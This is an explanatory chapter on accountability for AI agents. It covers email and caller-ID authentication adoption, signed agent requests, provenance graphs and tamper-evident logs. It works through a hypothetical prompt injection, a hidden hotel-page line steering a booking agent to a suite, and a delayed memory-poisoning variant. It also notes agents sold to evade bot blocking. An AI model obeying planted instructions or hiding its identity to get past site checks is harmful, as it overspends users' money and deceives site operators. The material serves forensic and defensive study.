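If the agency publishes a policy, its staff do the work, but much of the benefit goes to the people who receive its mail. Hu, Peng and Wang, in *Towards Understanding the Adoption of Anti-Spoofing Protocols in Email Systems*, contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine agreed to answer questions. One said that an email provider has little reason to set up SPF for itself but wants everyone who writes to its customers to have it. The administrators' own systems fitted that pattern, since seven of the eight that the researchers could examine checked incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but only three of those eight published both an SPF list and a DMARC policy.

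A strict policy can also block the owner's legitimate mail. One university administrator described departments that sign up for email marketing services without telling the central IT staff. Suppose the agency's sales team hired a company to send flight reminders, and nobody added that company to the SPF list or gave it a signing key. With a *reject* policy, the agency would then be asking Ana's university to refuse her reminder. Another administrator had decided the protocols weren't worth setting up until more people used them.

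We can't tell from nine volunteers how common each reason was. But fear of losing mail would explain why so many owners publish a policy and don't enforce it.

### Publishing and enforcing

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) compares earlier measurements of the million most popular domains with its own from May 2023. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) gives a figure for 2017. The latest figure comes from *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* by Berezin, who works for a marketing company and uses DNS data from the research project OpenINTEL.

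| Year | Share publishing a DMARC policy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.5% | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2015 | About 1% | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2017 | 4.6% | Hu and Wang |
| 2018 | 5.1% | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2022 | 11.9% | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2023 | 22.6% | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2026 | 45.8% | Berezin |

The figures up to 2022 use Alexa's popularity ranking and the later ones use a ranking called Tranco, so part of the jump in 2023 may come from a different selection of domains.

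Enforcement is much rarer. In October 2017, the owners of only 1.0% of the million domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject mail that failed. By July 2026, the owners of 21.5% asked them to do so for all failing mail. The most common policy in Berezin's data, which 58,064 domains publish word for word, is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. It includes no request to act on failing mail and no address for reports, so it doesn't stop forged mail or get the owner any reports of it.

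EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC services, got a similar result for the top 1.8 million domains, of which 52.1% published a policy and about 23% enforced one. Policies are much rarer among less popular domains. According to APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), a scan of 280 million active domains found policies on 15.9 million, or less than 6%.

### What changed senders' behaviour

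Telling domain operators about errors in their SPF lists had little effect. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 of them, and two weeks later the number of faulty domains had fallen by 3.3%.

Large email providers had more influence because they could refuse mail. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe since February 2024. Yahoo introduced similar rules that month, and Microsoft followed in 2025. In November 2025 Google began enforcing its rules more strictly, including by permanently rejecting mail that breaks them.

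Google's own figures show that the rules had a large effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. An earlier, weaker requirement had already cut such messages by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE's (2023) report on Google's announcement of the new rules. Only Google can count this mail, and it was also promoting the rules. An authenticated message can still be fraudulent, so the figures do not show how much fraud the rules prevented.

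The rules did less to increase enforcement. Berezin sees a clear jump in the number of published policies after February 2024, but the rules accepted a policy of *none*, and many domain owners adopted nothing stricter. Among domains that publish a policy, the share that enforce it fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the July 2026 count.

Governments have also set rules. dmarcian, another vendor, lists California's requirements and a Dutch rule that public bodies must adopt the standards or explain why they haven't. Worldwide counts of popular domains can't show how much adoption resulted from such rules and how much from Google's.

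### Reports that reveal forgotten senders

DMARC gives owners a way to test a policy before they enforce it. The agency can publish *none* along with an address for *aggregate reports*. Email providers that support reporting then send it a summary, usually once a day, of the mail they received under its name. One day's reports might contain this:

| Sending server | Messages | DMARC | What the agency works out |
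|---|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.10 | 8,200 | Pass | This is its own server |
| 198.51.100.7 | 1,400 | Fail | This is the company that sends flight reminders |
| 203.0.113.99 | 35 | Fail | Nobody recognises it, so it may be a fraudster |

The agency can authorize the reminder company, wait until its mail passes, and only then switch to *reject*.

Many owners don't use the reports this way. Ashiq, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *You've Got Report* that only 49% of the .com, .net, .org and .se domains with a DMARC policy requested reports. Most owners who requested reports had them sent to an outside company, but 26% of those arrangements had a configuration error that kept the reports from arriving.

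APNIC's article also casts doubt on the idea that reports lead to enforcement. Of the domains that moved from *none* to *reject* between 2022 and 2023, 70% had no report address in 2022. Some of these domains may never send mail, so their owners could reject everything without risk. One company can also change the policies of many domains at once. Ashiq and colleagues noticed that the domain company dan.com withdrew the policies of 1.3 million domains in May 2022. Reports may still matter to organisations with many forgotten senders, but a count of domains gives such an organisation no more weight than an unused web address.

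### Whether people act on warnings

An email provider can deliver a suspicious message with a warning and let the recipient decide whether to trust it. Hu and Wang sent forged messages to accounts at 35 email services and got at least one into the inbox at 33 of them. Only nine services ever displayed a warning. The Czech service Seznam put a green tick and the words "trusted address" beside a forged sender.

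The researchers then tested whether a warning helps. In a role-playing experiment, 425 people looked at screenshots of emails and said how they would respond. The warning clearly reduced the number who said they would click a link in a phishing email, for all four emails tested.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers paid 488 people for a survey about email habits, waited ten days, and sent many of them a fake message that appeared to come from the website that had recruited them. Among those who opened it, 46 of the 94 whose message had no warning clicked the link (48.9%), compared with 32 of the 86 whose message had one (37.2%). In a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance. Even if the warning helped, more than a third of the people who opened a message with one still clicked.

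This is a reason for the receiving system to enforce the rule where it can. If the airline's software detects that a request lacks valid authorization, it should refuse the sale instead of relying on Ana to read a warning.

### Caller ID

American phone companies use a similar system, STIR/SHAKEN, against callers who display false numbers. The company where a call starts signs it with one of three levels of *attestation*, here meaning how much the company vouches for:

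| Level | What the phone company vouches for | Share of calls arriving with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | 30.1% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | 3.3% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.3% |

The shares come from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* by TransNexus, which sells call authentication software. By March 2026, 42.7% of calls arrived signed, while the share at level A had fallen to 27.8%, according to the company's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026*.

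TransNexus attributes the missing signatures mainly to older phone networks that don't use internet technology and can't carry signatures. A call loses its signature if it passes through even one such network. TransNexus also suspects that some companies choose these routes to hide that they vouched for a bad call. Figures for 2025 from TNS (2026), which sells services against unwanted calls, fit the explanation that older networks lose signatures. 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers, many of which still run older networks.

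Even a call signed at level A can be fraudulent. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* describes falling confidence in calls signed at this level because of spoofing and poor signing practices at smaller carriers.

Agents face a problem similar to the one with older networks. If Ana's agent signs its requests but a shop along the way recognises customers only by a session cookie, the shop may pass on her order without identifying the agent. Attestation levels could still be useful for agents. An operator could declare whether it had verified both Ana and her approval of the purchase, only her account, or neither. The airline could then ask for the highest level before selling a non-refundable ticket.

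### Signed requests from agents

An IETF working group is developing *Web Bot Auth*, a method for automated visitors to sign their web requests. The company behind Ana's agent would publish a public key, and the agent would sign parts of each request with the matching secret key. The agency's website would look up the public key and check the signature, much as a mail server checks a DKIM signature. A valid signature ties the request to the holder of a key, but it doesn't identify Ana. It also doesn't prove that an AI model was involved, because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, an ordinary script could use the same identity.

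Few agents signed their requests in the most thorough independent count. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agents:

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Signs its web requests | 1 (OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent) |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection | 6 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

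The rows overlap, and more agents may sign by now. Because the index counts products rather than traffic, it doesn't measure how often agents that identify themselves visit websites.

Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports a traffic count from Arkose Labs, a company that sells bot detection, in which 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose considered legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. The figure depends on how Arkose recognises agents and decides which are legitimate, and Arkose benefits from a high number. It is still consistent with the index's finding that identification is rare.

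Some companies argue that their agents don't need to identify themselves. According to the index, Perplexity compares an AI assistant that fetches pages for a user to a human assistant. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, does not identify itself as an agent. The maker of Browser Use, another agent, advertises that the agent can browse "like a human" and get past systems that block bots. As *FP-Agent* (2026) notes, Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so it cannot reveal such agents.

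### The cost of identifying an agent

An agent that gives its name may lose access. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular websites in October 2026. They used the same software and network connection each time and changed only the line in which a program names itself. They then counted the sites that refused each name but served the same page to Chrome:

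| Name given | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

Most of these refusals did not match the sites' published rules. A site lists the visitors it does not want in a file called `robots.txt`. Of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for users, 88% came from sites whose file did not exclude those agents.

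The sites may have refused Chen, Chen and Karray's programs because their network address showed that they were not run by OpenAI or Anthropic. To test this, the researchers used Anthropic's real page-fetching program to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had failed to get, and it received 77% of them. The sites blocked only 2%, and in most other cases the program itself declined to fetch the page. This suggests that many sites will accept an agent if they can verify who runs it. However, the test covered only one company, and the real program also used different software, so its address may not explain the whole difference.

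Agents without a large company behind them have a reason to hide that they are agents. In a smaller part of the study, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome. Email senders who skipped DMARC were usually avoiding work, and Gmail could get them to adopt it by refusing their mail. But an agent may already do the work of identifying itself and be refused because of it.

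Identification also lets a site show agents different content from what it shows people. The researchers found a major news publisher that gave AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which it did not show to people using browsers. If the agency did something similar, Ana's agent might see only expensive fares, and Ana would have no reason to suspect it. Such cases were rare in the study. The operator could check for them by occasionally having the agent fetch the same page while presenting itself as an ordinary browser.

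### Who could impose a rule on agents

Google and Microsoft could change email because, by Berezin's count, they receive the mail for 38.6% of popular domains that accept email. For agents, the nearest equivalents are Cloudflare and Akamai, which stand between many websites and their visitors. They serve 49% of the sites in the study by Chen, Chen and Karray, and those sites account for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare already runs a programme for agents that sign their requests. A very large shop such as Amazon could also set its own rule, and so could a payment company, which sees purchases from many shops.

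At present, sites can refuse a known agent more often than an unknown one. Sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User 27% of the time but an unknown bot only 0.9%. A signing rule would have to treat a verified agent better than an anonymous one, or operators would have little reason to sign.

The rule's wording would matter too. Google asked for a DMARC policy, and many senders published one that did nothing. If Cloudflare asked only for a signature, the agency would learn which company runs Ana's agent but would have no evidence that she approved the purchase.

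Researchers, small companies and people who build agents with open software would be the most likely to be shut out. Signing should help them in principle, since anyone can create a key but few can get sites to recognise their network addresses. But a site that accepts only keys from an approved list would refuse an agent that Ana runs on her own laptop until someone added her key. Email has also become harder for small operators, and Berezin describes how difficult it is to get a new server's mail accepted. The share of popular mail domains that run their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026, though most of that decline probably has other causes, such as the convenience of hosted email.

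Websites could reduce the harm by copying DMARC's trial stage, first recording unsigned requests and telling operators about them, and only later refusing them. They could also exempt small operators, as Google does for anyone who sends fewer than 5,000 messages a day. But an attacker could stay under such a limit by spreading requests over many identities, and a single request can cost Ana 1,900 euros. For purchases, a threshold based on price would make more sense, so that an unsigned agent could still read the timetable or buy a bus ticket but not a business-class flight.

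## Linking records into a provenance graph

A signed request lets the airline check which agent sent it, but not what the agent read before sending it. The audit records described earlier have one parent each, which is enough to record a handover from one agent to the next but not a purchase that depended on Ana's message, a fare list and a web page. A *provenance graph* links each result to everything that went into it, so an investigator can start from Ana's ticket and follow every link backwards.

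### The PROV model

In April 2013, the W3C published PROV, a standard vocabulary for such graphs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines an *entity* as a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message or a ticket, and an *activity* as something that happens over a period of time, such as a sale. A PROV *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Ana, the airline and the AI agents that work for them are therefore all PROV agents.

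| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used` | An activity made use of an entity |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came from another, which affected it |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another, which keeps some of the responsibility |
| `hadPlan` | An agent relied on a plan during an activity |

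The name `hadPlan` comes from W3C's *PROV-O*, a version of the model for linked web data. In the notation below, the plan is the optional third item in `wasAssociatedWith`. PROV doesn't specify what a plan must look like, so Ana's request itself can be the plan.

Here is Ana's flight as a list of PROV statements:

```
wasAttributedTo(request, ana)

used(asking, request)
wasGeneratedBy(message-1, asking)
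wasAssociatedWith(asking, ana-assistant, request)
actedOnBehalfOf(ana-assistant, ana, asking)

used(ordering, message-1)
used(ordering, fare-list)
wasGeneratedBy(message-2, ordering)
wasDerivedFrom(message-2, message-1)
wasAssociatedWith(ordering, agency-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(agency-agent, ana-assistant, ordering)

used(selling, message-2)
wasGeneratedBy(ticket, selling)
wasAssociatedWith(selling, airline-agent)
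actedOnBehalfOf(airline-agent, agency-agent, selling)
```

A program can answer the query "what led to `ticket`?" by following the links backwards:

1. The activity `selling` generated the ticket and used `message-2`.
2. The activity `ordering` generated `message-2` and used both `message-1` and `fare-list`.
3. The activity `asking` generated `message-1` and used `request`.
4. The request came from Ana.

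The program doesn't need to understand the texts, but an investigator has to read them to see where the 300-euro limit disappeared. Someone must therefore have kept the texts, because the statements above contain only identifiers.

At step 2 the query splits into two branches, and it is unclear whether the second one matters, because the agency's agent opened the fare list but may have ignored it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used that paint, but most people would not say that the painting derives from it. If the agency knows that the fare list affected its order, it can add `wasDerivedFrom(message-2, fare-list)`, but PROV does not specify how the agency should find this out.

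### Statements without proof

PROV can express who was responsible for an action but can't prove it. A fraudster can falsely write `actedOnBehalfOf(fraud-agent, ana)` in valid PROV. *PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013), a companion document on finding and retrieving provenance records, warns that these records are not guaranteed to be correct. Readers have to decide whether to trust a record based on other evidence, such as a digital signature or the website that supplied it.

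Different parties may also publish contradictory records about the same event. PROV handles this with *bundles*, which are named sets of statements whose own provenance can be recorded. If the airline published one bundle about Ana's ticket and the agency published another, an investigator could see which company made each statement and when. A signature on each bundle would make it hard for either company to deny having published it.

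Even if every statement is true, PROV by design does not specify how much responsibility each party bears. In one of W3C's examples, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them bear some responsibility. A valid `wasAssociatedWith` statement can also include a plan but omit the agent that followed it, so a company could publish correct PROV about Ana's purchase without identifying any of the software involved.

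### Adding prompts and model calls

PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It represents each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its settings, and generates a response. Running a tool is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. Ordinary programs appear in the same graph, so an investigator can follow a wrong number from a sensor into a prompt, through the model's response and to what the agent did next.

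The researchers built this into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording scientific computing. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code and wraps the calls to the AI model. Flowcept then saves the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses while the agent works. So far it records only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the provenance model can also store details such as software versions.

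They demonstrated it on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible control settings, another program scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the print. The demonstration consisted of five queries:

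- What is the complete history of a decision, back to the first data?
- What did the agent decide for layer 2, from which options and for what reasons?
- Which prompt and response led to a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did faulty data originate, and how far did it spread?

The graph has the links needed to answer all five questions. But the paper does not measure how often a user would find the true cause of an error, or how much the recording slows the work. The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development.

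PROV-AGENT offers less for tracing authority. It connects a person or organisation to a whole campaign of work and describes no special type of record for an approval or a spending limit. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework closer to what Ana needs. Software passes high-impact actions to a person, who can approve, change or refuse them, and the decision goes into an "action provenance graph". The operator could also use the graph to count how often people overrule the agent, which may help spot approval fatigue.

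### When everything seems to depend on everything

People who investigate hacked computers have used similar graphs since the early 2000s. Their tools log each time a program reads or writes a file, opens a network connection or starts another program. The tools then read the log backwards from a suspicious file and keep every earlier event that could have affected that file.

To avoid missing the real cause of an output, a provenance tool assumes that the output depends on every input the program received earlier. This assumption works well for a program that reads one file, writes another and stops. But a browser may run for weeks, and the log does not show which of the pages it loaded led to a particular download. The tool therefore links the download to every page loaded before it. This problem is called *dependency explosion*, and it fills the graph with so many possible causes that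 the real one is hard to find.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a user who visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails in 29 minutes. The user clicks a malicious link in one of the emails, and the browser downloads a program that gives attackers access to the computer. An administrator later finds the program and traces it back to the browser, but the graph links the browser to more than 200 network connections, any of which could be the source.

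Timing doesn't help much. The connection closest in time to the download was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the moment the browser saved the file.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of building the graph, including these three:

| Method | Links in the graph | What the administrator can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system log | 354 | The right email and website, among hundreds of other candidates |
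| Split the program's work at each read from the network | 145 | No path back to the malicious email |
| Split it by the item being handled | 23 | The malicious email and website |

A graph's size is not a reliable measure of its usefulness. The second method (middle row) removed more than half of the links, including the ones the administrator needed.

### Forty documents and one payment

An AI agent can cause the same problem within minutes. A language model works from its *context*, all the text it receives for one response, and any part of that text may affect what it writes. Suppose Ana gives her agent 40 documents from a trip and asks it to file them and pay any open bill. The agent files 39 and, for the remaining one, pays 640 euros to an account she doesn't recognise.

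If the agent read everything in one context before acting, the graph contains 40 possible causes for the payment. If it had handled each document as a separate task, there would be only one:

```
One context      used(sorting, doc-1)
                 ...
                 used(sorting, doc-40)
                 wasGeneratedBy(payment, sorting)

Separate tasks   used(task-17, doc-17)
                 wasGeneratedBy(payment, task-17)
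```

The difference is larger for the whole job. With 40 documents and 40 results (39 filings and a payment), the single context gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 possible links between a document and a result, while the separate tasks give 40. How far splitting helps depends on how the agent organises the work:

| How the agent works | Documents that could have caused the payment |
|---|---|
| Reads all 40 in one context, then pays | 40 |
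| Reads in one context and pays after the 12th | 12 |
| Handles each document in its own task | 1 |
| Handles each in its own task, but checks the bill against a booking confirmation | 2 |
| Summarises each in its own task, then reads all the summaries and pays | 40 |

The explosion comes back in the last row because a misleading sentence in any document could have carried over into that document's summary. A drawback of splitting is that an agent that sees only document 17 won't notice that document 23 cancels the bill.

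### Splitting, pruning and labelling

Lee and colleagues built BEEP, which automatically splits a program's work into smaller units. They examined 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and email clients, and found that all of them spend their time in loops that handle one event after another. BEEP finds these loops by watching the program in training runs, then logs where each round of a loop begins and ends and when one round passes data to another. Across three simulated attacks, the resulting graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from an ordinary system log. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and used about 12% more space.

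Other systems split a program's work at different points. *ProPatrol* (2018) divides it by what the user is doing, such as reading one email or visiting one website. *HADES* (2024) divides it by login session, which also keeps every network connection from becoming a possible cause when an attacker moves between computers. Splitting is easier for an operator who builds an agent, because the operator decides where one task ends and the next begins and can record those boundaries.

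*Pruning* removes records that can no longer matter, such as those of a temporary file that a program deleted before anything else read it. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* describes LogGC, a system that made logs about ten times smaller this way without making investigations less accurate. Pruning an agent's records is riskier. If Ana's agent looked at five fares and bought the most expensive, she needs the records of the other four to show that it chose badly, even though they seem irrelevant to the ticket.

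*Information-flow labels*, also called taint tracking, follow the data itself. The system labels each input with its source, and every value computed from that input inherits the label. *ProTracer* (2016) alternates between this method and ordinary logging. For Ana's payment, the labels might look like this:

| Part of the payment | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to pay bills | Yes | Ana |
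| Amount | 640 euros | Document 17 |
| Recipient's account | An unknown account | Document 17 |

The payment software could also use labels to prevent harm by refusing any account number that comes only from a document and asking Ana to confirm it.

Labels are hard to keep narrow when a language model handles the documents. If the model reads all 40 and writes out the payment, a cautious system has to put all 40 labels on every part of the payment, which recreates the explosion. To avoid this, the operator could have a separate model call read each document and return only an amount and an account number, which ordinary code would then copy into the payment with their labels. But if a model reads everything before deciding which bills to pay, that decision still carries all 40 labels, even though the account number carries only one.

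We shouldn't expect a perfect solution to dependency explosion. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) proves that even for a simple database language, no program can always find the smallest set of inputs that a result depends on, so software can only approximate it. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of the forensic methods, concludes that existing approaches only reduce dependency explosion and that the fundamental remedy is to record finer detail. For a language model, that would mean recording how much each sentence in its context affected its answer, which logs of prompts and responses don't show.

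### Tracing a prompt injection

Return to the hotel page with a hidden line that tells booking agents to choose the most expensive room. Ana's agent reads it and reserves a suite:

```
used(booking, request)
used(booking, hotel-page)
wasGeneratedBy(reservation, booking)
wasAssociatedWith(booking, ana-assistant, request)
actedOnBehalfOf(ana-assistant, ana, booking)
```

An investigator who asks on whose behalf the agent acted correctly identifies Ana, and every token and signature in the delegation chain would support that answer. But the cause lies in the hotel page, which the investigator can find by asking what the booking used. The delegation chain alone can't lead to the page, because the page's author never received any authority from Ana.

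The second query works only if the operator recorded the page as it was when the agent read it, because the hotel may remove the hidden line the next day. PROV treats each version of a changing page as a separate entity, so the record should identify the version the agent read, and the operator should keep a copy. Even then, the trail may end at an anonymous guest review.

An injection can also take effect much later. Suppose the hidden line tells the agent to save a note, "Ana prefers suites", and three weeks later the agent books a suite for her next trip. The graph can connect the booking to the page only if it contains both the note, as an entity, and the activity that wrote it. If the agent's memory is a single file that it rereads and rewrites in every task, each booking will seem to depend on every page the agent has read. The 2020 survey warns that attackers can exploit some remedies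 for dependency explosion by staying inactive for a long time or adding intermediate steps.

Finding the page in the graph still doesn't prove that it caused the booking, since Ana might have asked for the best room available. One test is to take the page away and see what changes. Hu and colleagues define the *causal contribution* of a party (such as the developer of an add-on) in this way:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, with that party's decisions removed)

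The same calculation works for a web page. Suppose the operator reruns Ana's task 100 times with the original page, and the agent books a suite 62 times. In 100 more runs with the hidden line removed, it books a suite 4 times. The line's estimated contribution is 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58, which is strong evidence that it mattered. A single rerun would be weak evidence, because the agent may choose differently each time.

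To rerun the agent, the operator needs the saved inputs, the same version of the model, and a copy of the hotel's website that accepts pretend bookings. Hu and colleagues treat their measure as a theoretical ideal that investigators can only approximate, either through such reruns or from the records of a run. Their preliminary experiments suggest that software can estimate such contributions while an agent is still working, which could let an operator step in before the booking goes through.

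Removing one input at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two hotel pages contained the same hidden line, removing either one alone might change nothing, so both would appear harmless. The operator would have to remove them together, and 40 documents make 780 possible pairs. Following links in a graph would include both pages, but also everything else the agent read. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (2010) compared common rules for reasoning over provenance graphs with a leading formal definition of actual cause and found the two incompatible. It works better to list possible causes from the graph and then test them with reruns.

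### Graphs that people can use

*A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) says that a forensic provenance graph can have more than a million links. It cites a survey of technical managers responsible for security monitoring products, who thought a graph should ideally have about 10 to 100 links, given how much time analysts have. Ana's flight, with 15 statements, would fall within that range, as would the 23 links that BEEP produced for the malicious email, but the 354 from the ordinary log would exceed it.

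Agents can exceed that limit without any attack. In Souza and colleagues' printing workflow, each layer adds roughly a dozen links, so a print with 1,000 layers would have about 12,000. Because the agent considers its previous decision each time, the full history of the last decision includes the 999 before it. Their third query, which retrieves only the prompt and response behind one surprising decision, is probably more useful to a person than the complete history.

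An investigator can narrow a large graph in other ways. If Ana's agent made two strange payments, the investigator should first check the documents that appear in both histories. The investigator can also hide inputs that are the same in every task, such as the agent's standing instructions, and restore them if nothing else explains the payments. Any such filter may hide the real cause, so the full graph must remain available.

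Flowcept lets users ask questions in ordinary language, which an agent answers by searching the records. People who can't write database queries can then use the graph, but investigators have to rely on another language model to find and interpret the evidence. The agent should return the records along with its answer so that investigators can check it.

There is less evidence on whether graphs help people find the right cause. Lee and colleagues' figures show that the correct email remained in a much smaller graph, which is necessary for finding it. They don't measure how many administrators would find it, how long they would take, or how often they would choose the wrong email. A fair test for agents would give investigators the records of a job like Ana's, with a harmful instruction planted in one of the 40 documents, and count how many investigators identify that document.

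## Keeping logs that can serve as evidence

Every link in a provenance graph comes from somebody's log, and in a dispute that somebody may have a reason to change it. Suppose Ana complains about her ticket, and the agency produces a log in which her limit was 2,000 euros. An investigator has to ask several things before relying on it:

| Property | Question about the agency's log |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the entries since the system wrote them? |
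| Completeness | Are any entries missing? |
| Order in time | Did the limit change before or after the purchase? |
| Origin | Which system wrote the entry, and what software was it running? |
| Custody | Who has held the log since then, and who could have edited it? |

Cryptography helps most with integrity. It can make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning others can detect changes by calculation, but it can't stop someone who controls the disk from overwriting the log.

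### Chaining entries together

In a *hash chain*, the system stores a hash with each entry, computed from that entry and the hash before it:

```
Y[j] = H(Y[j-1] || D[j])
```

`H` is the hash function, `D[j]` is the text of entry number j, and `||` means that the two are joined together. Part of the agency's log might look like this:

```
Y[1] = H(Y[0] || "order from ana-assistant, max 300 EUR")
Y[2] = H(Y[1] || "order to airline, no max")
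Y[3] = H(Y[2] || "ticket received, 1900 EUR")
```

If someone changes 300 to 2000 in the first entry, `Y[1]` no longer matches the entry. Recomputing `Y[1]` breaks `Y[2]`, and recomputing `Y[2]` breaks `Y[3]`. Anyone who kept a copy of the original `Y[3]` can detect the change. But if nobody outside the agency has a copy, an employee can edit the entry, recompute all three hashes and present a chain that passes every check.

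### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, wanted to protect old entries from an intruder who later takes over the machine that keeps the log. Before logging starts, that machine shares a secret key, `A[0]`, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry it computes a *message authentication code* (MAC), a value that only someone with the key can produce or check. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one. Leaving out a fixed label in the second formula, the steps are:

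```
Z[j]   = MAC(A[j], Y[j])
A[j+1] = H(A[j])
```

Suppose an intruder breaks in after entry 500 and finds `A[501]`. Nobody can compute a hash backwards, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 480 or forge that entry with a valid code. The trusted computer still has `A[0]`, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

The intruder can delete entries but can't replace them. Nor can the intruder cut the log back to entry 480 and pass it off as complete, because a finished log must end with a closing entry, and creating a valid one at that point would require `A[481]`.

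From entry 501 onwards, the intruder can make the machine write anything, with valid codes. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey warns that such logs work only if the machine writes accurate entries in the first place. The scheme also assumes that the machine erases its old keys. An agency that planned to cheat from the start could keep a copy of `A[0]` and rewrite every entry.

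Ana couldn't check the codes herself, because she would need the key, and anyone who has the key can also forge entries. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) identify this lack of public verification as a weakness of logs that use shared keys. Digital signatures avoid this problem but take more computing.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. If a machine has a reliable connection, they recommend sending each entry straight to the trusted computer. Most agents need a connection to work, so their operators can usually send entries this way.

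### Short proofs from a tree

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs all the data in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

It uses a *Merkle tree*, in which a program hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the *root*, remains. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same structure. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash like this:

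```
entry:  H(0x00 || d)
pair:   H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The different prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. A log with four entries gives this tree:

```
              root
            /      \
         h01        h23
        /   \      /   \
      h0    h1   h2    h3
      |     |    |     |
      d0    d1   d2    d3
```

Suppose `d2` is the order for Ana's ticket. To prove that it is in the log, the agency supplies `h3` and `h01`. This is an *inclusion proof*, and Ana's auditor checks it as follows:

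1. Hash `d2` to get `h2`.
2. Combine `h2` with `h3` to get `h23`.
3. Combine `h01` with `h23` and compare the result with the root.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. When the log contained only `d0` and `d1`, its root was `h01`. If the auditor saved that value, the agency now needs to supply only `h23`. The auditor combines `h01` with `h23` and compares the result with the new root. If the agency had changed `d0`, it could not produce a valid proof.

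An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree. For a million entries:

```
log2(1,000,000) = 19.9, rounded up to 20 hashes
20 hashes x 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

Doubling the log adds one more hash. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than this, or 672 bytes.

The calculations also need little computing power. On a single processor core, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second, and 10,500 when it did not have to compute the signatures itself.

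### Showing different people different logs

The agency could still keep two trees, one with Ana's 300-euro limit and one without, and show each to a different auditor. Both trees would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a way to compare what different people have seen.

Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who adds an event immediately pass the signed root they receive to auditors, who compare roots and demand consistency proofs. They argue that a log is by definition not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check an entry. Ana's assistant would have to save the root that the agency returned with its confirmation, and somebody would later have to check the log against it.

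### When a record existed, and what produced it

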